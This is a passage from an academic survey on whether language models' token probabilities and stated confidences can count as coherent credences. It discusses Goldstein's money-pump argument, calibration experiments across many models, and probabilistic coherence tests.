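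The example works because it meets two general conditions. First, the likeliest hypothesis must have a weight below one half. If its weight were above one half, its answer to every question would have a token probability above 0.5, so the model would always give that hypothesis's answers, which are coherent. Second, the other hypotheses must vary enough. In the example, they disagree about A and about B, but agree on a figure for "A or B" that differs from the likeliest hypothesis's figure.

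The answers can also be incoherent when the hypotheses vary in a different way. Suppose we replace P2 and P3 with hypotheses on which "A or B" has probabilities of 20% and 50%, respectively, and which still differ about A and about B. If we ask how likely "A or B" is, the model answers "70%", as it should. But if we ask whether the probability is 20% or 50%, the most likely answer is "yes", with a token probability of 0.6.

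Preferences can be incoherent in the same way. If a model gives the ranking A > B > C a weight of 0.4, and gives 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. Someone could then use what philosophers call a money pump, charging the model a small fee for each swap until it is back where it started with less money.

### Picking one answer or averaging them all

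The same token probabilities yield coherent credences if we average the answers instead of picking one. The average for A is

$$0.4 \times 30\% + 0.3 \times 10\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 21\%$$

and the same calculation gives 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". Bets at $21, $25 and $46 guarantee no loss, because the two bets that the model buys cost exactly as much as it receives for the bet it sells. Goldstein gives these averages himself, as the credences of a person who was unsure which of the three hypotheses stated the objective chances.

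Averaging works because the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the probabilities of A and B on every hypothesis, and averaging preserves sums. Picking the most probable value doesn't preserve them, and neither does picking the middle value, which would give 20% for A, 20% for B and 30% for "A or B". De Finetti proved that a set of betting prices avoids a sure loss exactly when some coherent probability function agrees with all of them, and *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) applies this theorem to language models. The averages always pass this test if the hypotheses are coherent.

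Most chatbots sample their answers, and Goldstein says this makes the answers even less coherent. If we ask the three questions separately and the model samples from the distributions above, its answers obey the addition rule only about 17% of the time. But if we ask each question many times, the average answers approach 21%, 25% and 46%, which do obey the rule. Sampling adds random error to these averages, whereas greedy selection makes the same error every time.

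The incoherence in Goldstein's example comes from how the model picks its answer. Goldstein assumes that the token probabilities are coherent, so the argument gives us no reason to think that they aren't. In the first example, researchers who take the probability of "yes" as a credence would get 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B", as the axioms require. The incoherence that Li and colleagues measured in Qwen3.8-27B is a failure of semantic coherence, which Goldstein's argument doesn't predict.

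The argument is a bigger problem for researchers who use stated confidences, as Wagner and Abend recommend. If a researcher asks for each probability once, in a fresh conversation, and the model is as uncertain as the one in the example, the stated figures can be incoherent even if the token probabilities behind them are coherent. The researcher can avoid this by averaging the possible figures, weighted by their probabilities, but that means using token probabilities after all. Averaging also doesn't show that the result is a credence. If the three weights reflected a disagreement between groups of writers, 21% would be the writers' average opinion.

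### Coherence within one conversation

Goldstein considers three ways to defend language models. He accepts that his argument may fail if we ask all the questions in one conversation, because the model then reads its earlier answers. If it has already written that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely, a very capable model could be certain that "70%" comes next. Each conversation could then have its own agent with coherent beliefs, even if the underlying model has none.

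However, the order of the questions could determine what such an agent believes. Suppose that the model uses each answer to rule out hypotheses. If we ask about A first, it answers "30%", which leaves only P1, so it then gives 40% for B and 70% for "A or B". If we ask about "A or B" first, it answers "30%", which rules out P1, so it must then give 10% or 20% for A. Both conversations are coherent, but the model's confidence in A depends on which question came first. Coherence within a conversation may therefore show only that the model can make its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

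Goldstein compares these agents to resolute choosers, who stick to an earlier choice even when their current preferences favour something else. He asks whether a person who bet coherently only when she remembered her previous bets would have rational beliefs, and leaves the question open. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects resoluteness as a way to avoid exploitation, on the grounds that its problems become clear once we spell it out.

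As a compromise, Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing for coherence only within that role. This excludes contradictions between different characters the model plays. But if the questions are in separate conversations, the model can't see its earlier answers, so its answers could still be incoherent in the way Goldstein describes.

### Whether token probabilities play the role of beliefs

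The second defence is that a model could have coherent credences inside it even if its answers are incoherent. Goldstein illustrates this with a person trapped inside a language model who can control only its token probabilities. Her bets would be incoherent, but she would still have beliefs and desires, and might try to choose bets whose first letters spelled "help". He applies the idea to the credences that Hofweber and colleagues derive from token probabilities and to the beliefs that other researchers look for in a model's activations. He thinks neither has the functional role of belief, meaning the causes and effects that make a state a belief.

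According to Goldstein, a person combines her beliefs and desires to estimate how attractive each action is, then picks an action that she rates highly. A language model's software picks a token according to its probability, without anything corresponding to a desire. He adds that token probabilities can't themselves be estimates of attractiveness, because the two combine differently. If A and B are exclusive and each has a probability of 0.3, "A or B" has a probability of 0.6. But if A and B are equally likely prizes worth $10 and $20, "A or B" is worth $15.

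This describes only the last step, in which software turns token probabilities into text. Whatever determines those probabilities could include both beliefs and desires. Goldstein concedes this, and calls his point "instructive but not definitive in principle". A network could contain credences and utilities that together make the token for the best action the most probable.

Token probabilities can also depend on how much a model values its options without being equal to those values. Suppose that a model values actions A, B and C at 3, 2 and 1, and chooses between any two of them with probabilities proportional to these values. It then chooses A over B with a probability of 0.60, B over C with 0.67 and A over C with 0.75. Greedy selection, which always picks the more probable action, would never produce a cycle here. Yet the same probabilities fit a distribution over all six rankings in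 which no ranking has a weight above one third. Goldstein claims that intransitive choices are guaranteed once a model spreads its probability over enough rankings, but this example shows that they also depend on how it spreads it. He mentions rules of this kind in a footnote and leaves them for later work. Reward-based training similarly makes highly rewarded outputs more probable.

But these replies don't show that token probabilities are beliefs. When a model is offered a bet, the probability of "accept" should depend on the stakes as well as the model's credence, so it is closer to a preference. The probability of "Yes" after a factual question is a better candidate for a credence, but it plays no direct part in the model's later answer to a separate prompt about a bet. This is a problem for Hofweber and colleagues, who want a rational system's inner states to explain its behaviour, but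 less of a problem for anyone who treats token probabilities as signs of credences. The same inner state could make "Yes" more probable after the factual question and "accept" more probable after the offer, and experiments can test whether the two probabilities are correlated.

Goldstein also objects that even if inner states caused the outputs in the right way, the outputs would still lack the coherence of rational action. But this incoherence depends on the software that picks the answers. A developer could leave the network untouched and have a program average the possible prices before placing a bet, and the system would then bet coherently, at $21, $25 and $46. It would be odd if this change to the program gave the network beliefs it lacked before. Goldstein and Levinstein say that questions about representation are mainly about language models, while questions about action are mainly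 about the chatbots built on them. On that division, the sure loss shows that a chatbot acts incoherently but leaves open what the model inside it represents.

The 2019 post *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, on the philosophy blog M-Phi, describes arguments of this type as judging mental states by the choices they lead to. The judgement is fair only if the states are responsible for the bad choices. In the casino, the same token probabilities lead to a sure loss under one rule for picking an answer but not under another.

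People are incoherent too, but Goldstein thinks we can explain their behaviour as an attempt to get what they value, disturbed by noise or particular biases. He thinks a better explanation of a model's behaviour is that it follows its token probabilities. This explanation is correct, but it doesn't tell us why the token probabilities are what they are. If the best account of that involved credences, we could describe greedy selection as one more bias in how the model expresses them. We would need independent evidence for the credences, though, and Goldstein is right that his opponents can't simply assume them. His more recent work with Levinstein is less pessimistic. They find it natural to describe coding agents, which plan, test and revise long pieces of software, in terms of beliefs and desires, but they leave open whether language models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs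 require.

### How near-certainty can prevent incoherence

A model could also produce coherent answers by giving up semantic coherence. Goldstein imagines one that treats some questions as primary and adjusts its other answers to fit. If it said "no" to A and "no" to B, it would give "no" a probability of 1, or perhaps 0.51, for "A or B". Treating simple sentences as primary and complex ones as secondary would not always work. If exactly one of three simple claims is true and the model has said "no" to two of them, it has to say "yes" to the third, which is also simple.

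This would also make the model worse at predicting text. People who accept A usually accept "A or B" as well, so "yes" should have a high probability. If the right probability is 0.8, the lowest expected log loss is 0.50. A model that gave "no" a probability of 0.51 would have an expected loss of 0.71, and one that gave it a probability of 1 would have an infinite expected loss. Training therefore tends to favour semantic coherence, although Goldstein accepts that the reversal curse shows that this tendency is imperfect.

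The remaining option is for the model to give one answer to each question a high probability. If token probabilities are semantically coherent and the most probable answer to each of three questions has a probability above 2/3, greedy selection can't produce any of the contradictions above. The hypotheses that disagree with a given answer have a total weight below 1/3, so those that disagree with at least one of the three answers have a total weight below 1. Some hypothesis must therefore agree with all three, and since it is coherent, so are the answers. The same reasoning applies to rankings. For n questions, each probability has to be above 1 − 1/n, so a probability of 0.999 for each answer guarantees coherent answers to up to 999 questions.

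Extreme token probabilities can therefore prevent the incoherence that Goldstein describes, even when the model's credences aren't extreme. For example, a model could be almost certain to write "21%" for A, "25%" for B and "46%" for "A or B".

Goldstein doubts that a language model could be like this. He argues that text about probabilities is as varied as any other text, so a good predictor has to spread its probability over several answers, and that training usually penalises extreme predictions. This is plausible for pre-training. He mentions reward-based training only in a footnote, as irrelevant to his argument, but it often pushes a model towards a single answer. If the reward is based on the Brier score and the three weights are accurate, the best answer about A is the average, "21%", with an expected penalty of 0.166, compared with 0.174 for "30%". Without a penalty for changing the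 model, this training would favour putting all the probability on "21%", which would produce both the coherence and the near-certainty that Goldstein thinks a next-word predictor can't have. A model that wrote out its reasoning could also calculate the average first, after which "21%" would be almost the only sensible continuation. His conclusion that language models can *never* be ideally rational is therefore too strong, even if his argument is correct for a pre-trained model that has to answer at once.

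A model's answers can be semantically incoherent even when its token probabilities are near-certain. In the Milky Way example, the model gives "Yes" a probability well above the threshold of one half on each of two questions, yet the two answers contradict each other. Uncertainty between coherent hypotheses can't explain this, so the model must be treating the questions as if they were about different things.

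Experiments on preferences also suggest that incoherence has sources other than Goldstein's mechanism. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and found that their choices were generally transitive. Violations appeared only in versions Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions. If violations came mainly from a wide spread of probability over rankings, we would expect more of them in the purely pre-trained versions, because post-training tends to narrow that spread.

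## Experiments on extreme token probabilities and calibration

When a model gives answers a token probability of 0.99, we can at least check how often they are right. The results depend heavily on how developers trained the model and on whether it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### How researchers measure calibration

A researcher asks a model many questions with known answers, records the probability of each answer and sorts the answers into bins by probability. In each bin, she compares the average probability with the share of answers that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each bin:

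$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 200 questions:

| Answers in bin | Average probability | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10, and most of it comes from overconfidence in the top bin.

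Probabilities can have a low ECE and still be useless. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, point out that a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% has a perfect ECE. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, similarly warn that a model whose probabilities are all nearly the same has a low ECE if that value happens to match its accuracy. Many researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

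A model can be perfectly calibrated and still incoherent, as in Li and colleagues' example of the ten claims. But if a test includes the negation of every claim, a perfectly calibrated model can't have a general tendency to say "Yes". Exactly half of the statements are true, so the average probability it assigns to them must be 0.5.

Calibration also does not show that the probabilities are the model's own credences. Keeling and Street cite the warning that a model could just be imitating a calibrated person.

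### Calibration before and after post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested pre-trained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They showed each model a question with lettered options and read off the probability of each letter, so that an answer's probability was not split among synonyms. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tasks, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

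"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (Kadavath et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which models saw one proposed answer at a time and were asked whether it was true or false. The 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Its extreme probabilities were therefore the least reliable, even though its average calibration was good.

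Another of their experiments casts doubt on how much this calibration reflects judgements about each answer. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and the models strongly avoided the new option. A coherent model would assign "none of the above" the probability left over from the other options. The models may have been good at comparing the listed answers without being good at judging whether any of them was right.

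The following year, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, using part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pre-trained model's probabilities for the four answer letters generally matched how often those answers were correct. Calibration was significantly worse after post-training.

The same token probability can also correspond to different levels of accuracy in different models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were correct 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability.

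Tian and colleagues tested whether post-trained chatbots could state better probabilities than their outputs implied. Many companies did not disclose token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and used the frequency of the most common answer as the implied probability. They compared this with the confidence the chatbot stated, either for a single guess or for the best of four guesses in the same reply. The table gives the ECE for two of the five chatbots on trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and TruthfulQA.

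| Model and method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, frequency | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, stated, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Llama 2 70B, frequency | 0.151 | 0.266 | 0.405 |
| Llama 2 70B, stated, one guess | 0.071 | 0.196 | 0.386 |
| Llama 2 70B, stated, four guesses | 0.069 | 0.105 | 0.231 |

Stated confidence had the lower error in every comparison here, but it was not always better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate a model is when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over all cut-offs. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, this score was 0.865 with frequencies and 0.793 with the stated confidence in a single guess. Although the frequencies were on the wrong scale, they contained more information about which answers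 were right.

### Newer models

Müller and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of up to 20 models from five providers, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When they asked for a single letter, many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option whatever the question, so the probabilities were almost useless for spotting errors. Mistral's models were an exception. Calibration was also worse on questions that required several steps of reasoning than on questions that required recalling facts.

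In a second experiment, Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions and compared four measures of confidence. The only well-calibrated measure was how often a model reached the same answer over ten attempts. Stated confidence was poorly calibrated because the models kept choosing from a few high numbers, which in instruction-tuned models were unrelated to accuracy. Tian and colleagues got much better results for stated confidence, possibly because their questions mostly had short factual answers, while Müller and colleagues' questions often took over a thousand words of working. Asking a model to check its own reasoning does not reliably improve calibration. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that such checks generally improved the calibration of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, but made Anthropic's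 Claude more overconfident.

Post-training does not always damage calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared pre-trained and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC at every size and on all three measures of confidence. By contrast, Nakkiran and colleagues included a comparison of a pre-trained Mistral model with two fine-tuned versions in their evidence that post-training can break calibration. Since Müller and colleagues found that Mistral's models largely avoided this problem, the details of post-training probably matter more than the model family.

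### Coins, dice and cards

In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney and Wails tested whether token probabilities match known chances. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts, such as "Flip a coin" and "Pick a Shakespeare play", and told the models to give only the result. A second version of each prompt added words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". They sampled five answers to each version and averaged the answers' token probabilities. In each pair of figures below, the first is for the plain prompt and the second is for the prompt with the added words.

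| Prompt | True chance | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.5 | 1.0, 0.998 | 1.0, 0.999 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 0.7, 0.978 | 0.52, 0.5 |
| Six-sided die | 0.167 | 0.3, 0.593 | 0.96, 0.924 |
| Roulette | 0.026 | 0.08, 0.2 | 0.13, 0.16 |
| Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.979, 0.4 | 0.66, 0.2 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.6, 0.994 | 0.4, 0.13 |
| Book of the Bible | 0.015 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2 |
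| Bingo ball | 0.013 | 0.872, 0.7 | 0.09, 0.04 |
| Country hit by a dart | 0.004 | 0.783, 0.6 | 0.227, 0.19 |
| Month and day | 0.003 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.36, 0.028 |

Every answer was a possible outcome, but the probabilities were mostly far too high. Both models answered "heads" and "4" every time. Explicit wording generally brought GPT-4.1's probabilities closer to the true chances, though often only slightly. The same wording moved DeepSeek-Chat's probabilities further from the true chances on four prompts, including the playing card prompt, where the probability rose to 0.994 and the model always picked the seven of hearts.

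The direction of these errors is uninformative because any departure from equal chances raises the average probability of the sampled answers. If a model gives outcome i a probability of $p_i$, that average approaches $\sum p_i^2$, which is lowest when all the outcomes are equally likely. Only the size of the gap is informative. DeepSeek-Chat's reported probabilities may also differ from those its software sampled from. Five 4s in a row on the plain die prompt would have had less than a 1% chance if their average probability were 0.3.

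The coin result is strong evidence against reading every token probability as a credence about an outcome. No coin was tossed, so there was no outcome for the model to be overconfident about, and a probability of 0.999 for "heads" correctly predicts what the model will write. Both models could also describe the correct chances in words, as we would expect if they had settled on "heads" as their answer.

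A story about a random event gives the model something to have a credence about, at least within the story. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), Lovering and colleagues used sentences in which someone blindly draws a marble from a bag of 17 red and 99 blue ones, so the chance of red is 17/116, or about 0.15. Toney and Wails report that the models' probabilities for the colours did not match such chances and changed with the wording. Even here, a model that predicts text well might not give "red" a probability of 0.15, because people who write stories don't choose the colour at random.

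### Near-certain answers after written reasoning

As Damani and colleagues suggested, a model's final answer mostly repeats the conclusion its reasoning has already reached. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested how this affects token probabilities in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They measured how well each confidence score ranked right answers above wrong ones. If a score ranks answers well, throwing out the least confident ones first should lower the model's error rate. The prediction rejection ratio compares this drop with the drop from throwing out the wrong answers first, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a random one.

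The table gives the ratio for Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, for the same model prompted to reason, and for a version trained to reason. "Agreement" is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one.

| Task and score | Direct answer | Prompted reasoning | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds, token probability | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| Pet breeds, agreement | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
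| General knowledge, token probability | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| General knowledge, agreement | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| Expert subjects, token probability | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| Expert subjects, agreement | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| Mathematics, token probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Mathematics, agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

On all four tasks, reasoning made token probability a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Reasoning did not make agreement a better guide when the task was naming pet breeds, where it also did not improve accuracy, but it did on the other three tasks. Token probabilities rose by about the same amount for wrong answers as for right ones.

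To test whether the model was repeating answers from its reasoning, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 general-knowledge answers that also appeared in the reasoning. They hid every mention of the answer there and recalculated the answer's probability. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 measured without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same problem disrupted a planned comparison of token probabilities and stated confidence as predictors of accuracy. When a model named an answer in its reasoning, this biased the token probabilities that followed. However, some reasoning models keep their final probabilities spread out. Müller and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered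 several and were about as well calibrated as their pre-trained versions, or better. They suspect that the models differ because of how they were trained, but could not check this.

### Averaging over reasoning paths

*PiCSAR* (2025), a method for choosing between chains of reasoning, divides the probability of a chain and its answer into two factors. One is the probability of the reasoning r given the question x, and the other is the probability of the answer given both. The final token probability is only the second factor. To find the probability that the model will answer "Yes", we have to add up the products over every path its reasoning could take:

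$$p(\text{Yes} \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(\text{Yes} \mid r, x)$$

Suppose the final probability of "Yes" is 0.99 on 70% of the paths and 0.01 on the other 30%. The average is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, a value that no single path would produce.

A credence that the model has before it reasons would have to reflect this average, because every run starts with the same model and the same question. Whether a run ends at 0.99 or 0.01 depends on which tokens the software sampled along the way. We can't list every path, but we can estimate the average from a sample, with a standard error of about 0.14 for ten runs and 0.045 for 100. Counting the "Yes" answers is almost as precise, so using the final token probabilities adds very little precision.

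A model's credence could change after reasoning, just as a person has good reason to be more confident after checking a sum. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method that trains models to state one probability before reasoning and another after it. The first estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, and the second estimates how likely its answer is to be correct. But 0.99 is too high in this example even as a credence after reasoning. "Yes" and "No" can't both be right, so at least 30% of the runs end in a wrong answer, while the token probabilities imply that only about 1% do.

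The average could still differ from the credence, because averaging doesn't remove the false certainty that comes from a settled choice of answer. Agreement was well calibrated in Müller and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that this problem was modest for the models and questions they tested.

### Whether extreme probabilities still rank claims

When a model answers directly, a higher token probability usually indicates that the answer is more likely to be right. The ratios of 0.43 to 0.71 for Qwen3-VL-8B are far better than chance, even though that model had been post-trained. Fine-tuning can even improve how well token probability ranks answers. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), fine-tuning raised the prediction rejection ratio for average token probability from 0.064 to 0.345 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, but the ratio stayed close to 0 on the mathematics problems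 of GSM8K.

Rounding probabilities can erase a ranking present in the model's output. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 look almost identical, but their odds differ by a factor of about 100. Researchers testing whether extreme values are informative should therefore compare log odds. This won't help much if the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because even small differences may then reflect how often it has already mentioned the answer.

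### Whether recalibration recovers a credence

The simplest way to correct extreme probabilities is temperature scaling. A researcher finds the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on questions with known answers, then uses it on new questions. Kadavath and colleagues found that the token probabilities of a chatbot trained with human feedback were badly calibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on three different tests. That one temperature worked for all three suggests that post-training had mostly made the probabilities more extreme while preserving the information in them. They caution that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that temperature scaling can't correct.

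Temperature scaling doesn't remove contradictions. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns 0.999 into 0.94 and 0.9 into 0.71, so the probabilities of the two answers about the stars in the Milky Way would add up to 1.65 instead of 1.9. No temperature can move a probability from above 0.5 to below it, so "Yes" would still be the more likely answer both times.

Unlike temperature scaling, some methods can move probabilities past 0.5, but they may achieve good calibration by discarding most of the information in the model's original probabilities. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested several methods on models' stated confidence in their text labels. When GPT-5-mini rated how emotionally aroused a text was, its confidence had an ECE of 0.668. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.372, with a Brier score of 0.251, about the same as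 assigning 50% to every rating. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that can also shift every value up or down, reduced the ECE to 0.035. For the smaller GPT-5-nano, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.488 to 0.000, with a Brier score of 0.063. If 6.7% of the ratings were correct, a predictor that assigned 0.067 to every rating would get the same two scores without using the model's confidence at all.

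Even when recalibration keeps the model's information, the result may not be its credence. Suppose that answers with a token probability of 0.99 are right 80% of the time. The model might have a credence of 0.8 and a token probability that is too high, or it might have a credence of 0.99 and be overconfident. Recalibration produces 0.8 in both cases, because it adjusts token probabilities to match how often the answers agree with the researcher's answer key. It recovers a credence only if the model's credences were already calibrated. To find out whether they were, we would have to test whether 0.8 or 0.99 better predicts the model's bets and other decisions.

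A corrected probability is even harder to attribute to a model when the correction draws on another model. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a pre-trained model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version without changing either model's parameters. The corrected confidence might predict accuracy very well, but if the two models disagree, it is unclear which model's credence it would be.

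Retraining can change a model's credences or teach it to report something new. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to their models and trained it, along with the rest of the network, to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. They used 30 sampled answers per question as training data. After training on trivia alone, the 52-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a passage-completion task. Adding that task and others to the training data raised the second figure to 0.85. If the extra output had simply reported a credence the model already had, it should have worked better on tasks it was not trained on.

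Kadavath and colleagues trained two language models of equal size, A and B, on different text, and then trained each to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. The predictions depended partly on which questions the particular model could answer. A's average prediction was 0.463 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only B answered correctly. B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477, respectively. If the predictions had depended only on how hard a question is for people, each model's two averages would have been closer. Still, the differences are only about 6 percentage points, so much of what the predictors learned was probably common to both models.

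## Tests of probabilistic and logical coherence

Calibration tests work only for questions with known answers. Coherence tests don't need known answers because they check whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent, so a researcher could use them even for questions about the number of stars in the Milky Way. But most published coherence tests measure stated confidence, and their results don't transfer directly to token probabilities. A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can violate the same coherence rule in opposite directions.

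### How the tests work

A researcher chooses questions whose probabilities must stand in a known relation, usually asks each one in a separate conversation, and checks the relation. These are the most common tests:

| Test | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $P(A) + P(\text{not-}A) = 1$ | Rain 0.5, no rain 0.6 |
| Conjunction | $P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$ | Rain 0.3, rain and wind 0.4 |
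| Partition | Exclusive options that cover every possibility add up to 1 | Three candidates for one post, 0.5 each |
| Implication | If A implies B, $P(A) \le P(B)$ | Snow 0.4, snow or rain 0.3 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one claim get the same probability | "A beats B" 0.7, "B loses to A" 0.5 |
| Total probability | $P(A) = P(B)P(A \mid B) + P(\text{not-}B)P(A \mid \text{not-}B)$ | Rain 0.5, but 0.4 if the wind rises and 0.2 if it doesn't |

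In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten checks of this kind to the probabilities that models stated for real events. They used a language model to write sets of linked questions, and tested most of their forecasters on 5,000 sets.

Checking rules one at a time can miss contradictions that involve many events. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against all of a model's stated probabilities at once. They asked models how likely a stock's return on the next trading day was to fall in a given range, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. In one case, one model stated 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the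 third, but their sum is 0.7833.

A trader can exploit this with bets that each pay a third of a dollar. She buys one on each of the smaller ranges for about $0.261 in total and sells one on the whole range for about $0.272. If the return is between −1 and 1, one of the bets she bought pays exactly what she owes. Otherwise, none of the bets pays. Either way, she keeps

$$\frac{0.8167 - 0.4000 - 0.3833}{3} \approx 0.0111$$

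for each dollar of total stake. The general formula is

$$\text{profit} = \max_{b}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i), \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability of event i, $b_i$ is the stake on it (negative for a bet sold) and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, finds the best stakes exactly. The profit is zero only if the probabilities are coherent.

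The profit also equals the smallest amount by which we must let each probability move to make them all coherent. In the example, we would raise the first two by 0.0111 and lower the third by 0.0111. For a claim and its negation, the profit is half the difference between 1 and the sum of their probabilities. Asking about more events can raise the profit but never lower it, so profits from different sets of questions are not directly comparable.

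This measure treats probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a claim and its negation the same as 0.89 and 0.01, since both pairs miss 1 by 0.1. Paleka and colleagues use a different measure, in which the trader deals with a market whose prices respond logarithmically to her bets. If a claim and its negation have probabilities a and b, her guaranteed profit is

$$V = -2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

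This is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. For the 0.999 and 0.9 in the Milky Way example, it is about 2.1, more than 200 times the value at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. A model with extreme token probabilities can therefore look much worse on this measure than on the other.

### Token probabilities of "yes" and "no"

Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B with its written reasoning switched off. Of the 160 items, 100 asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 60 asked which answer a medical study supports. For the 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, the table gives the direction and average size of the gaps.

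| | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the gap from 1 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average gap, keeping its sign | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 4 | 47 |

The token probabilities rarely showed the contradiction in the Milky Way example, a "yes" to both questions. The bridge principle doesn't explain the gaps either. The median combined probability of "yes" and "no" was 0.968, and leaving out pairs in which the combined probability was below 0.8 after either question barely changed the average gap.

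A uniform bias toward "no" doesn't fit the results. Exactly one of three labels applied to each item, so a coherent model's probabilities that the label is X must average 1/3, and its probabilities that the label is not X must average 2/3. The token probabilities averaged 0.24 and 0.50. When Li and colleagues replaced "not X" with "either Y or Z", which means the same thing here, the average fell to 0.43. The averages were furthest below the coherent values for statements that covered two labels, whether or not they contained the word "not".

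This makes it hard to recover a credence by subtracting a fixed bias. For the label meaning that one sentence follows from another, the model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.11 when asked whether the label applied and 0.42 when asked whether it did not. Adding the same amount to both so that they sum to 1 gives the label a probability of about 0.35, while multiplying both by the same factor gives 0.21. We can't determine from the two answers which correction is right.

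Extreme token probabilities were hardly more coherent than moderate ones. The average gap was 0.296 when the first answer was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.272 when it was at least 0.4 away from 0.5. In many of the extreme cases, the model gave "yes" almost no probability when asked whether a label applied, and far too little when asked whether the label did *not* apply.

### Token probabilities of sentence completions

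Another way to test token probabilities is to have the model complete a statement. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* with 12 pre-trained models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. For example, they compared the probability of "dog" after "A golden retriever is a" with its probability after the negated version.

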